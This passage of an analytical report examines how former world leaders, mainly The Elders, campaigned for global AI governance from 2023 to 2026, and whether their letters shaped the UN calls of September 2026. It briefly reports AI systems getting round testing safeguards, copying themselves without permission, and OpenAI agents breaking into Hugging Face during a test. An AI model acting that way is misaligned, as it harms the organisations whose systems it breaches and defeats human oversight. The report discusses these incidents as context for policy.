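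Three days after the report came out, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York. The compact is a non-binding political agreement on digital technology. On AI, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue, both of which the General Assembly created in 2025. They also asked Guterres for options for voluntary funding to help poorer countries build expertise. They did not agree to create an agency or begin negotiating a treaty.

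The panel and the dialogue match two of the Advisory Body's recommendations. Negotiators must have settled most of the compact before they saw the final report, but the Advisory Body had published an interim version the previous December and consulted governments throughout. The Elders have a much weaker claim to have influenced the creation of the panel or the dialogue, because they had asked for neither in 2023. They had asked for an agency, and Robinson appealed directly to the Advisory Body for one, but it did not recommend one.

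### From a safety agency to a "norm-setting body"

On 21 October 2024, The Elders welcomed the compact's provisions on AI and urged governments to put them into practice, especially the panel and the dialogue. They still called AI without proper global governance an existential threat and wanted "meaningful and enforceable regulation". But they no longer asked for a safety agency, a treaty to create one or a referral to the International Law Commission. This change began while Robinson was still chair, before Juan Manuel Santos took over.

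The Elders began an AI programme in 2026, and on its page they ask governments to "work towards a global norm-setting body", which would agree standards for building and using AI. The atomic agency also sets standards, but it matters mainly because it can send inspectors. The new wording omits inspection, both nuclear models, the founding treaty and the legal route to it, and the appeal for a particular government to act first.

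They still want governments to set the rules together, strengthen existing law and establish new legal frameworks. Their clearest demand for a binding agreement now concerns autonomous weapons, where they support completing negotiations already under way. That aim is narrower than regulating all advanced AI, but it has the advantage that governments are already taking part.

The Elders have not explained why they changed the wording. They may have noticed that nobody had taken up the original request. Global agreements had also become harder to reach. Philippe Metzger, head of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards organisation, said in 2026 that consensus had become "much more difficult" in a more fragmented world, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*.

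A norm-setting body can still influence how countries behave. The Advisory Body pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no founding treaty, but its members review one another's laws, and the reputations of countries that fall short suffer. Civil aviation has a stronger sanction, since countries can refuse access to airlines that do not meet agreed safety standards. An AI body modelled on either example could put real pressure on governments and companies, and governments could perhaps set one up faster than an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

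But The Elders have not said whether they want anything of that kind. Their phrase would also cover a committee that publishes non-binding principles, and many such committees already exist. Their success will also be harder to judge than it was in 2023, when they asked for a specific step that a government could take or not take. Supporters could describe almost any new forum on AI as progress towards a norm-setting body.

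## The open letters and declarations of 2024 to 2026

Between February 2024 and September 2026, former leaders signed or issued at least six public calls for international action on AI. Robinson or Santos backed each one. The requests range from better governance in general to a prohibition on building superintelligence. The vaguer requests are hard to assess, since almost any government action could count as a response.

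### A broad appeal and two calls for prohibitions

The Elders and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the first text, the long-view leadership letter, on 15 February 2024, the day before the Munich Security Conference opened. They addressed it to world leaders and to everyone seeking office in a year of many elections. The Elders (2024) listed the prominent signatories, eleven of whom had led a country. Eight of these were current or retired Elders, and the other three were Gordon Brown of Britain, Julia Gillard of Australia and Óscar Arias of Costa Rica.

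Only one clause of the policy requests concerned AI. The signatories wanted governments to finance clean energy, restart nuclear arms control talks, conclude a pandemic treaty and "start to build the global governance" that would keep AI from becoming a runaway risk. They admitted that they did not yet know how significant the risks from AI would be, a milder position than that of the Seoul statement of May 2023. According to Duncan's *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity*, Santos's comment for the launch was about short-term thinking and carbon emissions, not AI.

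Governments adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, but by July 2026 Santos was describing a breakdown of nuclear arms control between the United States and Russia. On AI, the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue arguably count as a start, but the UN's advisory body was working on such institutions before the letter came out, so the letter probably made little difference. It did not attract a mass following either. The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* shows 2,672 signatures, fewer than the institute's annual report gives.

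On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the second text, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at a UN meeting in New York. Its signatories urged governments to agree on these international prohibitions by the end of 2026 and to ensure they were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised the call with a research centre at Berkeley that Stuart Russell founded. Robinson and Santos signed, as did Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy, and Francisco Sagasti, a former president of Peru.

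The organisers left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats rather than to the signatories, but *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the campaign's website, gives examples of two kinds. Some concern what people do with AI, such as letting it authorise a nuclear launch or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without human permission or helping someone build a biological weapon. Leaving the list open probably made it easier to recruit a wide range of people, including senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but it also left governments with no text to accept or reject.

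FLI published the third text, the Statement on Superintelligence, a month later, on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It has no named addressee, though only governments could impose such a prohibition.

Signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings are possible because the prohibition would begin as a total ban but could later be lifted. Nobody specified who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough. FLI's own poll found that 64%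 of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, but the prohibition would apply to everyone else too.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published two different definitions of superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The press release on FLI's website, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks" instead. A prohibition based on the second definition would start to apply much sooner.

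Robinson is the only former leader FLI named in the release. In her comment for it, she praised AI's promise for human rights and the planet but said the pursuit of superintelligence "threatens to undermine the very foundations of our common humanity".

Santos probably did not sign. The release does not name him, and neither does the list of well-known political signatories in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, which includes Robinson. He could still be among the more than 134,000 people who have signed the statement, but the institute had already worked with him and would have had good reason to publicize the signature of a former president who holds a Nobel Peace Prize and chairs The Elders.

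### Three declarations in 2026

The Elders organised the fourth text themselves and issued it in London under the title *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. Austin dates it to 27 March 2026 in *Mandela's Legacy in Action*. Sixteen people signed it. The five former leaders were listed first: Santos, Gro Harlem Brundtland, Helen Clark, Elbegdorj Tsakhia and Robinson. Most of the others were researchers.

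They addressed governments worldwide and picked out three areas for urgent action:

- peace and security, where they said armed forces were putting commercial AI into weapons prematurely
- the rule of law and human rights, including mass surveillance and political disinformation
- the environment, because data centres use so much electricity and water

The signatories also rejected three common excuses for not regulating AI: that it changes too quickly, that companies will regulate themselves, and that competition between countries matters more than public safety. Their requests were weaker. They asked for a "more inclusive global dialogue" and a broader idea of AI safety, but not for a treaty, an agency or any prohibition.

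That may have been necessary to bring the coalition together. Yoshua Bengio and Russell have spent years warning about losing control of advanced AI, while Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman are better known for criticising what AI companies and armed forces already do. Five months earlier, Robinson, Bengio and Russell had all signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but the London text does not use the word. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, supported the declaration from within government, but no government is known to have changed a policy because of it.

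The fifth text came out of a three-day meeting in July 2026 at Borgo Laudato Si', in the grounds of the Pope's summer residence. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War organised the meeting. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (Dumont, 2026) reports that more than 200 people took part. *Humanity at the Threshold* (The Elders, 2026) reports that Santos signed the resulting declaration, as did Denis Mukwege, a Congolese gynaecologist who works with The Elders. The published declaration has no list of signatories, so it is unclear whether any other former leader signed.

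This text has the most specific requests of the six. In Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the participants asked for:

- an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems
- legal liability for developers whose models break the principles that the developers have published
- no fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, unless people can monitor and halt it
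- a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", with shared mechanisms for verification and evaluation

They addressed these requests to governments, companies, researchers and international organisations, depending on the subject. The proposed treaty goes further than the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions because it would cover the systems that feed information to commanders as well as the launch order. The word "reckless" is too vague, because every nuclear-armed state would say that its own use of AI was careful. Negotiators would have to define which uses to forbid. There is no sign that nuclear-armed states have started negotiating such a treaty.

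On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, The Elders published the sixth text, their *AI Principles for Leaders*. Most of the principles are broad, with one-word titles such as "Humanity", "Trust" and "Solidarity". "Restraint" is more specific and rules out weapons that select their own targets. Under "Independence", The Elders warn leaders that they cannot govern an industry while depending on it for advice, infrastructure or campaign support. This warning is slightly at odds with the preamble, where The Elders tell leaders to listen to the AI companies that are "crying out" for stronger governance.

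The Elders also make their important request in the preamble, writing that the United States and China must take the lead in starting negotiations on common AI safety standards. In 2023 they had asked any willing country to begin. Naming the two leading AI powers is more realistic about who has to agree, but it also makes the request easier to refuse. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement*, FLI's response to that week's meetings (Aguirre, 2026). Nothing suggests that he was responding to The Elders.

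### Do they want AI to slow down?

| Text | Addressed to | Main request on AI | Former leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-view leadership letter, February 2024 | World leaders and election candidates | Start building global governance | Eleven, including Robinson and Santos |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Governments | Agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026 | Robinson, Santos, Letta, Sagasti |
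| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Robinson |
| London declaration, March 2026 | Governments worldwide | Regulate urgently and hold a more inclusive global dialogue | Robinson, Santos, Brundtland, Clark, Elbegdorj |
| Vatican declaration, July 2026 | Governments, companies, researchers and international organisations | Make a coordinated slowdown possible and ban reckless uses in nuclear command | Santos |
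| AI Principles for Leaders, September 2026 | National leaders, especially in the United States and China | Start negotiating common safety standards | The Elders as a group |

The requests conflict most obviously over how fast AI should be developed. Robinson signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and Santos signed one for a coordinated slowdown. The group they both belong to later wrote in its *AI Principles* that the goal of international cooperation "is not to slow progress" but to make AI safe, trustworthy and beneficial.

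Robinson's position is easier to defend. In its press release, FLI presented the prohibition as an alternative to slowing AI down, in which developers would build controllable tools for medicine or energy but not superintelligence. Someone could consistently want fast progress on those tools and no progress on superintelligence.

In practice the two are hard to separate, because the leading companies build general-purpose models, and the improvements that make a model better at biology or programming also bring it closer to superintelligence. A government that took the prohibition seriously would have to stop some training runs before anyone knew exactly what they would produce. That would slow progress at the frontier, even if that was not the purpose.

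Santos's position is harder to reconcile with the *AI Principles*, because the text he signed in July, about two months before The Elders published them, uses the word "slowdown". He has a few possible defences. The Vatican participants asked governments and companies to "enable" a slowdown, which could mean preparing ways to slow AI development without using them yet. The *AI Principles* describe the goal of cooperation, and a measure can slow development even if that is not its goal. People who sign a joint declaration also rarely agree with every line, and Santos did not mention a slowdown in his own speech at the Vatican.

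These defences make the texts logically compatible, but a minister who read both would still not know whether Santos wants the leading companies to slow down. American and Chinese negotiators may ask that first, since each side fears that the other would not slow down. The Elders probably chose the September wording to reassure governments, because elsewhere in the *AI Principles* they insist that "setting rules does not mean falling behind". If so, the wording is sensible diplomacy, but it drops the clearest request that Santos or the Elders had made.

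A smaller mismatch concerns institutions. The Red Lines campaign suggests an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify that companies and countries respect the limits. The Elders had stopped asking for such an agency by late 2024, and Robinson and Santos signed the campaign's call a year later. The campaign warns, however, that its explanations may not reflect every signatory's views.

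Former leaders have been more consistent on autonomous weapons. The Elders reject weapons that choose their own targets, the Red Lines examples include a ban on killing without meaningful human control, and the London signatories objected to the premature use of commercial AI in weapons. Former leaders have also consistently said that governments, not companies, should set the limits.

### How campaigns and journalists used the names

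The Global Call for AI Red Lines put former heads of state first in the title of its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The release counted "9 former heads of state or ministers" among more than 200 individual signatories. The number on the campaign's website later rose to 11.

That category includes both former national leaders and former ministers. The campaign does not say which eleven people it means, but four of the prominent signatories on its website were heads of state or government: Robinson, Santos and Sagasti as presidents, and Letta as prime minister. Six more were ministers, in Greece, Argentina, Portugal, Italy, France and Taiwan. So about a third of the eleven had led a country. At launch the number was probably three of nine. The release names Robinson, Santos and Letta, and coverage at the time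 reported only two former heads of state, which suggests that Sagasti signed later.

All of this is true, and a former finance minister such as Yanis Varoufakis of Greece may well know more about negotiating than a ceremonial president. But a reader who saw the headline and then the number nine could easily think that nine former presidents had signed.

The Elders wrote the preamble to the *AI Principles* "as former Heads of State and Government", although not every member has been one.

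Journalists made the most use of the former leaders' names when few bigger celebrities were involved. Duncan's article on the long-view letter, for *The National* in Abu Dhabi, had "Former world leaders" in the headline and Gordon Brown in the first sentence. Kenyan coverage of the London declaration also put them first, as in Citizen Digital's *Former presidents, Nobel Laureate and global AI experts urge governments to act* (2026). That article carried a photograph of Santos with Thigo, so the Kenyan connection may have mattered as much as the presidents did.

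Transformer's article on the Red Lines call, *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, left former leaders out of its headline but listed "two former heads of state" after ten Nobel laureates in its opening sentence.

They almost vanished from reports on the Statement on Superintelligence:

- Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) began with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, followed by Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher.
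- Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) led with Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon.
- Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* made a similar choice.

This pattern is based on only a few articles, but it makes sense because a former president is much less newsworthy next to a prince than in a list of professors. The statement also drew far more signatures than the long-view letter, which had eleven former leaders, so former leaders are not what attracts the public. If Robinson's name helped the statement, it more likely did so among officials and diplomats, which newspaper coverage would not show.

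### The end-of-2026 deadline

As of early December 2026, governments have not reached an international agreement on AI red lines. They are very unlikely to reach one with working enforcement by the end of the year.

The organisers do not seem to have expected one. In the call itself, signatories asked for an agreement that was already in operation by the end of 2026. But the organisers' suggested steps lead only to a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement launching them. A treaty would come later. Comparing their suggestions with what happened gives a fairer measure of progress:

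1. **The New Delhi summit, February 2026.** States could have endorsed a first set of red lines there. The campaign reports that it held a meeting during the summit, but not that any state endorsed a list.
2. **The UN scientific panel.** The organisers hoped for a brief on red lines that are clear and possible to verify. In September the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", which supports the case for prohibitions without saying what they should be.
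3. **The Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026.** An outcome document could have summarised agreed red lines. Guterres's child safety pledge overlaps with one of the campaign's examples.
4. **A resolution or ministerial statement by December.** The closest thing so far is a declaration that AI must stay under human control, which 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted on 21 September.

That week Guterres also called for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, according to People's Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). This proposal is for future work, so it does not meet the deadline either.

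Some red lines existed before the campaign began. The European Union bans certain uses of AI within its market, and UNESCO's 193 members adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. Despite its wide support, the recommendation is not binding, so the governments that adopted it can still use AI for these purposes.

The campaign points out that coalitions of smaller states have produced binding treaties without the great powers, as they did on landmines in 1997. But most of the landmine treaty's benefit comes from the countries that joined, whereas a treaty on frontier AI would achieve much less without the United States and China.

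Smaller states would still have some leverage through their markets. Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, wants every country to exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. If enough countries did this, failing to meet them could become expensive, but a company could still develop a dangerous model at home.

### Whether the letters change anything

Governments and companies can ignore an open letter without penalty. Semafor noted that Silicon Valley did not heed FLI's 2023 request for a six-month pause. When the Red Lines call came out, Transformer predicted that it was unlikely to affect concrete governance, mostly because of American opposition. It cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which says that too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations". A year later that prediction looks right. The administration disagrees with what the former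 leaders want, so their signatures cannot overcome its opposition.

Supporters can reply that letters have their effect earlier, by getting a subject onto the agenda. A letter can give officials a shared phrase, show a cautious minister that respectable people hold the same view, and bring together people who then keep meeting. If so, it is a mistake to expect a treaty within 15 months.

The Red Lines campaign has the best evidence of having drawn attention, though mostly from people who already work on AI policy. By its own count, it engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries within six months. UNESCO's civil society and academic network on AI ethics devoted one of its subgroups to red lines, and the campaign says that the 2026 International AI Safety Report recognised them as an emerging idea in governance.

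Other parts of the campaign's account are less convincing. The organisers say the same six kinds of risk, including loss of control, autonomous weapons and mass manipulation, "surfaced independently" at every workshop. But the workshops were part of a campaign that had already published its concerns, so the participants' answers were hardly independent. In a passage about momentum since the launch, the organisers also list Pope Francis among the political leaders who have voiced support for binding rules, although he died five months before the launch.

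Recent events, rather than the letters, could plausibly explain the attention AI received at the UN in September 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and the UN panel's warning about safeguards followed. Governments might have adopted much the same declarations without the letters. The *AI Principles* cannot have caused the 22-country declaration, because both appeared on the same day and the governments must have agreed their text beforehand. The earlier letters could have helped, but nobody has identified a government that cites one as its reason for acting. Aguirre, whose institute organised two of the letters, welcomed the "groundswell" among world leaders without claiming credit for it.

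The participants at the Vatican ended their declaration with a line from the manifesto that Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists issued in 1955. Governments did not renounce war, as the signatories had asked, but the manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately from 1957 onwards. Historians often credit those meetings with helping to prepare the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. The Red Lines campaign comes closest to that model, because its organisers kept bringing diplomats and researchers together after the launch.

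## The United Nations in September 2026

The week of 21 September 2026 is probably the best test so far of whether former leaders influence governments on AI. Some of the national leaders in New York for the UN General Assembly asked for an international institution somewhat like the one The Elders had proposed in 2023. They gave their reasons in public, which governments rarely do, so if former leaders had helped bring about the request, there was a fair chance of finding some evidence of it.

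### What the sitting leaders asked for

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, released their appeal on the Monday. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they and their fellow signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They made three requests:

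1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

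Counts of the signatories differ. At the launch, 22 people had signed, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Two were from Finland, Stubb and the prime minister, Petteri Orpo. Aguirre gave the total as 22 countries, but that is the number of people. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries plus the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, since the call is open to more leaders, or someone may have counted the Commission twice.

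Eighteen of the 22 signatories are heads of state or government, among them Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

The requests are weaker than they look. The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing, but only governments can make it mandatory. Most of the leaders could have promised to legislate at home, but the text contains no such promise. The call also leaves out most of what former leaders had been supporting. It has no list of red lines, no prohibition on superintelligence and no slowdown, and it does not mention nuclear command. A week later, Mark Brakel, the policy director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), responded by asking for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement,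 which the leaders had not mentioned either.

An interviewer on Norwegian radio asked Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digital minister, what an appeal changes. He more or less accepted the doubt behind the question and said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the leading research. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) reported the exchange for the broadcaster NRK in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*.

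The signatories have some leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and the Commission enforces rules for one of the world's largest markets. The call does not threaten to use these advantages, although a group of countries that threatened to use them together would be hard to ignore.

### Who stayed out

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. These include both countries with leading AI companies, so the 20 governments that signed were mostly asking for control over activity in other countries.

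The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in the Global Times. He said his government would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, but would watch it closely. This position leaves some room for cooperation on safety, but very little for an international institution with powers over American companies.

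China's absence is harder to interpret. In 2025 it proposed its own global AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, so it doesn't object to international institutions on principle. It may not want to join one that European governments designed.

Britain and France each seem to have preferred their own initiative. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20, according to Stanciuc. Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that France intended to take part in the race to build frontier AI, but that countries should be able to audit the models themselves rather than depend on "a handful of private actors".

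Macron's own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety, followed on 10 November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the Red Lines campaign that Robinson and Santos had joined, said the call was too weak. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published the same day, governments wrote that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone, and that advanced AI was an unprecedented driver of progress.

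The September call had not persuaded companies to sign. But Robinson had complained about companies' voluntary promises after the Seoul summit in 2024. On 18 November, Carney was still calling the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026).

### How close the call came to The Elders' proposal

The sitting leaders wanted an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Four proposals from 2023 to 2026 can be compared directly:

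| Proposal | What the institution would do | How it would come about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Elders, May 2023 | Oversee AI safety, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency | A treaty, drafted by the International Law Commission at a government's request |
| UN Advisory Body, September 2024 | Monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that states meet their obligations | Not yet, but perhaps later if the risks became more serious |
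| The Elders, 2026 | Agree standards for building and using AI | Governments would "work towards" it |
| Sitting leaders, September 2026 | Set standards, enable verification and convene states at capability thresholds | UN members would "explore" creating it |

The institution the sitting leaders called for would have a role in verification, so it would do more than the "norm-setting body" The Elders were asking for by 2026. It resembles The Elders' older proposal, which they had stopped making two years before. A call based on their 2026 requests would probably have been milder.

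The UN Advisory Body's report is a closer match. The body had described an agency that would become necessary once certain warning signs appeared, and the leaders' thresholds work in a similar way. Thresholds were also familiar from AI companies' safety policies and from the 2024 Seoul summit, where governments agreed to work on them. Officials could therefore have found the idea in several places, and The Elders were not the most obvious one.

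The 2026 leaders left out the Elders' legal route. They mentioned neither a treaty nor a deadline, and a government can explore an idea for years. Stubb went a little further in his own comment, encouraging UN members to take steps to create such bodies. NRK's summary said the institution would summon states that cross the limits, which makes it sound like a court. In the English text, states simply meet when AI capabilities cross the thresholds.

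The two founders of the call were no clearer than the former leaders had been about how fast AI should develop. Støre said development should go at a pace that lets people keep control. Stubb said countries could cooperate, which he thought best, or compete, or take a third option. That option is to withdraw in the Finnish version of his comment, but to slow development down in the Norwegian version. The Norwegian version could therefore be read as opposing a slowdown, which the Finnish version does not mention.

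### Did former leaders have anything to do with it?

According to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), researchers, experts and the heads of the largest American AI companies had been issuing warnings in the weeks before the call, and António Guterres had named uncontrolled AI as one of three existential risks to humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises. The call itself refers to the recent incidents, the most prominent of which was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

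Several heads of AI companies were saying that development had to slow down, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had the full support of Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen. It is much easier for a prime minister to call for control of an industry when its own leaders are asking for something similar.

Press accounts of how the call began, including one in *The Wall Street Journal* on 23 September about a leaders' group chat, describe the summer's incidents and messages between sitting leaders. Sitting leaders also had many ordinary chances to talk. Støre and Carney issued a *Joint statement by Prime Minister Carney and Prime Minister of Norway* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) from Ottawa the day before the launch, mainly about security and economic growth in the Arctic.

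Neither the call nor the Finnish announcement mentions The Elders, Gro Harlem Brundtland or any other former leader outside the UN. There is no documented contact between them and the two founders about the call.

There were certainly ways for such contact to happen:

- **Norway.** Støre advised Brundtland when she was prime minister and worked for her again when she ran the World Health Organization. She signed The Elders' London declaration on AI in March 2026.
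- **Finland.** Stubb is a member of Club de Madrid and spoke at its 2020 meeting on digital governance.
- **Kenya.** Philip Thigo, the technology envoy, supported the London declaration, and President Ruto signed the call six months later.

Of these, the Kenyan connection is the most interesting, because it involves the same subject, the same year and a serving official. But Thigo was already working on AI governance, so he may have supported both texts for the same reasons. Brundtland's link to Støre is more personal, but it is weaker evidence because a prime minister knows many people and most of them don't shape his AI policy.

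If personal ties mattered a great deal, one might expect the former leaders' own countries to sign. Seven active Elders have led a country. Two of those countries, Norway and Ireland, signed, while Colombia, New Zealand, Liberia, Mexico and Mongolia did not. Two out of seven is higher than the rate for all UN members, about one in ten. But seven countries is a tiny sample, and Norway and Ireland are wealthy European states that often join initiatives of this kind.

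In 2023 The Elders urged world leaders to work on AI "in a spirit of co-operation not competition". Stubb framed the choice in nearly the same terms, as do many people who talk about AI at the UN.

The timing is the best argument against a large role for The Elders. They made their request in May 2023, and for more than three years no group of national leaders took it up. Then AI agents broke into a company's systems, the heads of AI companies warned of the danger, and the call appeared within about two months. The Elders' advocacy since 2023 can't by itself explain a sudden change in September 2026, and the *AI Principles* they published on the same day as the call can't either.

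The idea of an international institution would almost certainly have been in circulation without The Elders, although a defender of the group could reasonably say that somebody has to keep it there until events create an opening. OpenAI's leaders had suggested such an institution before The Elders did, Guterres had supported it, and the UN Advisory Body had worked out what it might do.

Private influence remains possible, since the Elders prefer to work quietly and a telephone call from Brundtland to Støre would leave no public record. But the possibility of such a call is not evidence of influence, because anyone Støre knows could also have called him privately.

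Stubb's own career is a more telling comparison. In 2020 he was a former prime minister with a university post, speaking on a panel at a meeting where Club de Madrid and its partners launched a social contract for AI. No government is known to have adopted it. In 2026 he was a president, and leaders from 19 other countries signed his text. AI had changed a lot in between, and he had not been the one promoting the social contract. Still, as president he had diplomats who could circulate a draft and other leaders who needed to stay on good terms with him, neither of which he had in 2020.

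### Company chiefs at the Security Council

On Wednesday 23 September the Security Council discussed AI and international security, with briefings from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. The Council therefore heard from both the company whose agents had carried out the July break-in and the company they had broken into. According to Aguirre, the three men called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

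Their requests overlap a good deal with the first two in the leaders' call. Common testing standards would also suit large companies, which might otherwise face different rules in each country. The Council was taking advice on regulation from people it might want to regulate, though that doesn't make the standards a bad idea. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had complained the day before that a handful of technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel.

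No member of The Elders is known to have briefed the Council on AI. At its meetings in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025, the invited experts came from companies and universities:

- Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2023
- Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford in 2024
- Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, both academic researchers, in 2025

Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, has addressed the Council on AI several times. He spoke as Secretary-General, and the Council would have heard from anyone in that post.

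The Elders know how to get invited to brief the Council. Robinson briefed it on preventing conflict in June 2019 and on the UN Charter in January 2020. A former president and human rights chief has as much to offer on those subjects as almost anyone. When the subject was AI in September 2026, members wanted to know what had gone wrong and what the companies would do about it. Only the companies could answer the second question, and Robinson had said that she did not understand the technology.

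There is still a case for inviting a former leader alongside the company chiefs. Santos, who was speaking elsewhere in New York that day, could have explained how a commander under pressure uses an uncertain warning or how enemies come to trust an agreement, neither of which is Altman's specialty.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Santos spoke at a forum on autonomous weapons, held at Nigeria House. Former leaders had a documented role in the event, which The Elders co-sponsored with FLI, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the UN Human Rights Office and six governments: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines. The sponsors wanted the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, meeting in Geneva in November, to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument.

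By then, the governments' expert group had already adopted a report by consensus, and earlier in September more than 70 states had joined statements saying they were willing to start negotiating, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Beate Meinl-Reisinger, Austria's foreign minister, said states had agreed on "elements for a future instrument", while Anna Hehir, who leads the institute's work on military AI, called the report a draft text. A draft treaty has to answer the hardest questions, such as what counts as human control, which a list of elements can leave open.

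Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the forum that the report set a minimum and left room to go further. Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, came closest to the main difficulty when he said that rules must assure states that restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests. A government that expects its enemy to cheat will not give up a useful weapon, even if the humanitarian case for doing so is strong.

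The convention has nearly 130 members and decides by consensus, which makes that difficulty worse. Russia, a member, voted against a General Assembly resolution in December 2024 that only arranged further talks. The resolution passed with 166 votes in favour because the Assembly decides by majority. Supporters could use the Assembly to negotiate a treaty without Russia's consent, but the treaty would not bind Russia.

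The decision in Geneva is a limited measure of Santos's influence. More than 70 states had declared their willingness to negotiate before he spoke, so a decision to negotiate would not show that he had persuaded them. A single objection could also stop the negotiations, even if he had persuaded many governments. A government that changed its position after meeting him or The Elders would be better evidence, but FLI does not identify one in its account of the forum.

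The governments on the platform, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines, had supported a treaty for years and did not need persuading. FLI quotes five speakers at length, but not Santos. His background could still be useful. He was a defence minister in wartime, so he is better placed than most campaigners to tell generals that an army can accept limits on its weapons and still win, though the people who most need to hear this were probably not at Nigeria House.

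This is a better use of a former leader than the campaign for an AI agency. The Elders joined a process that governments were already running and asked for a decision that a particular conference had the power to make.

### The race for Secretary-General

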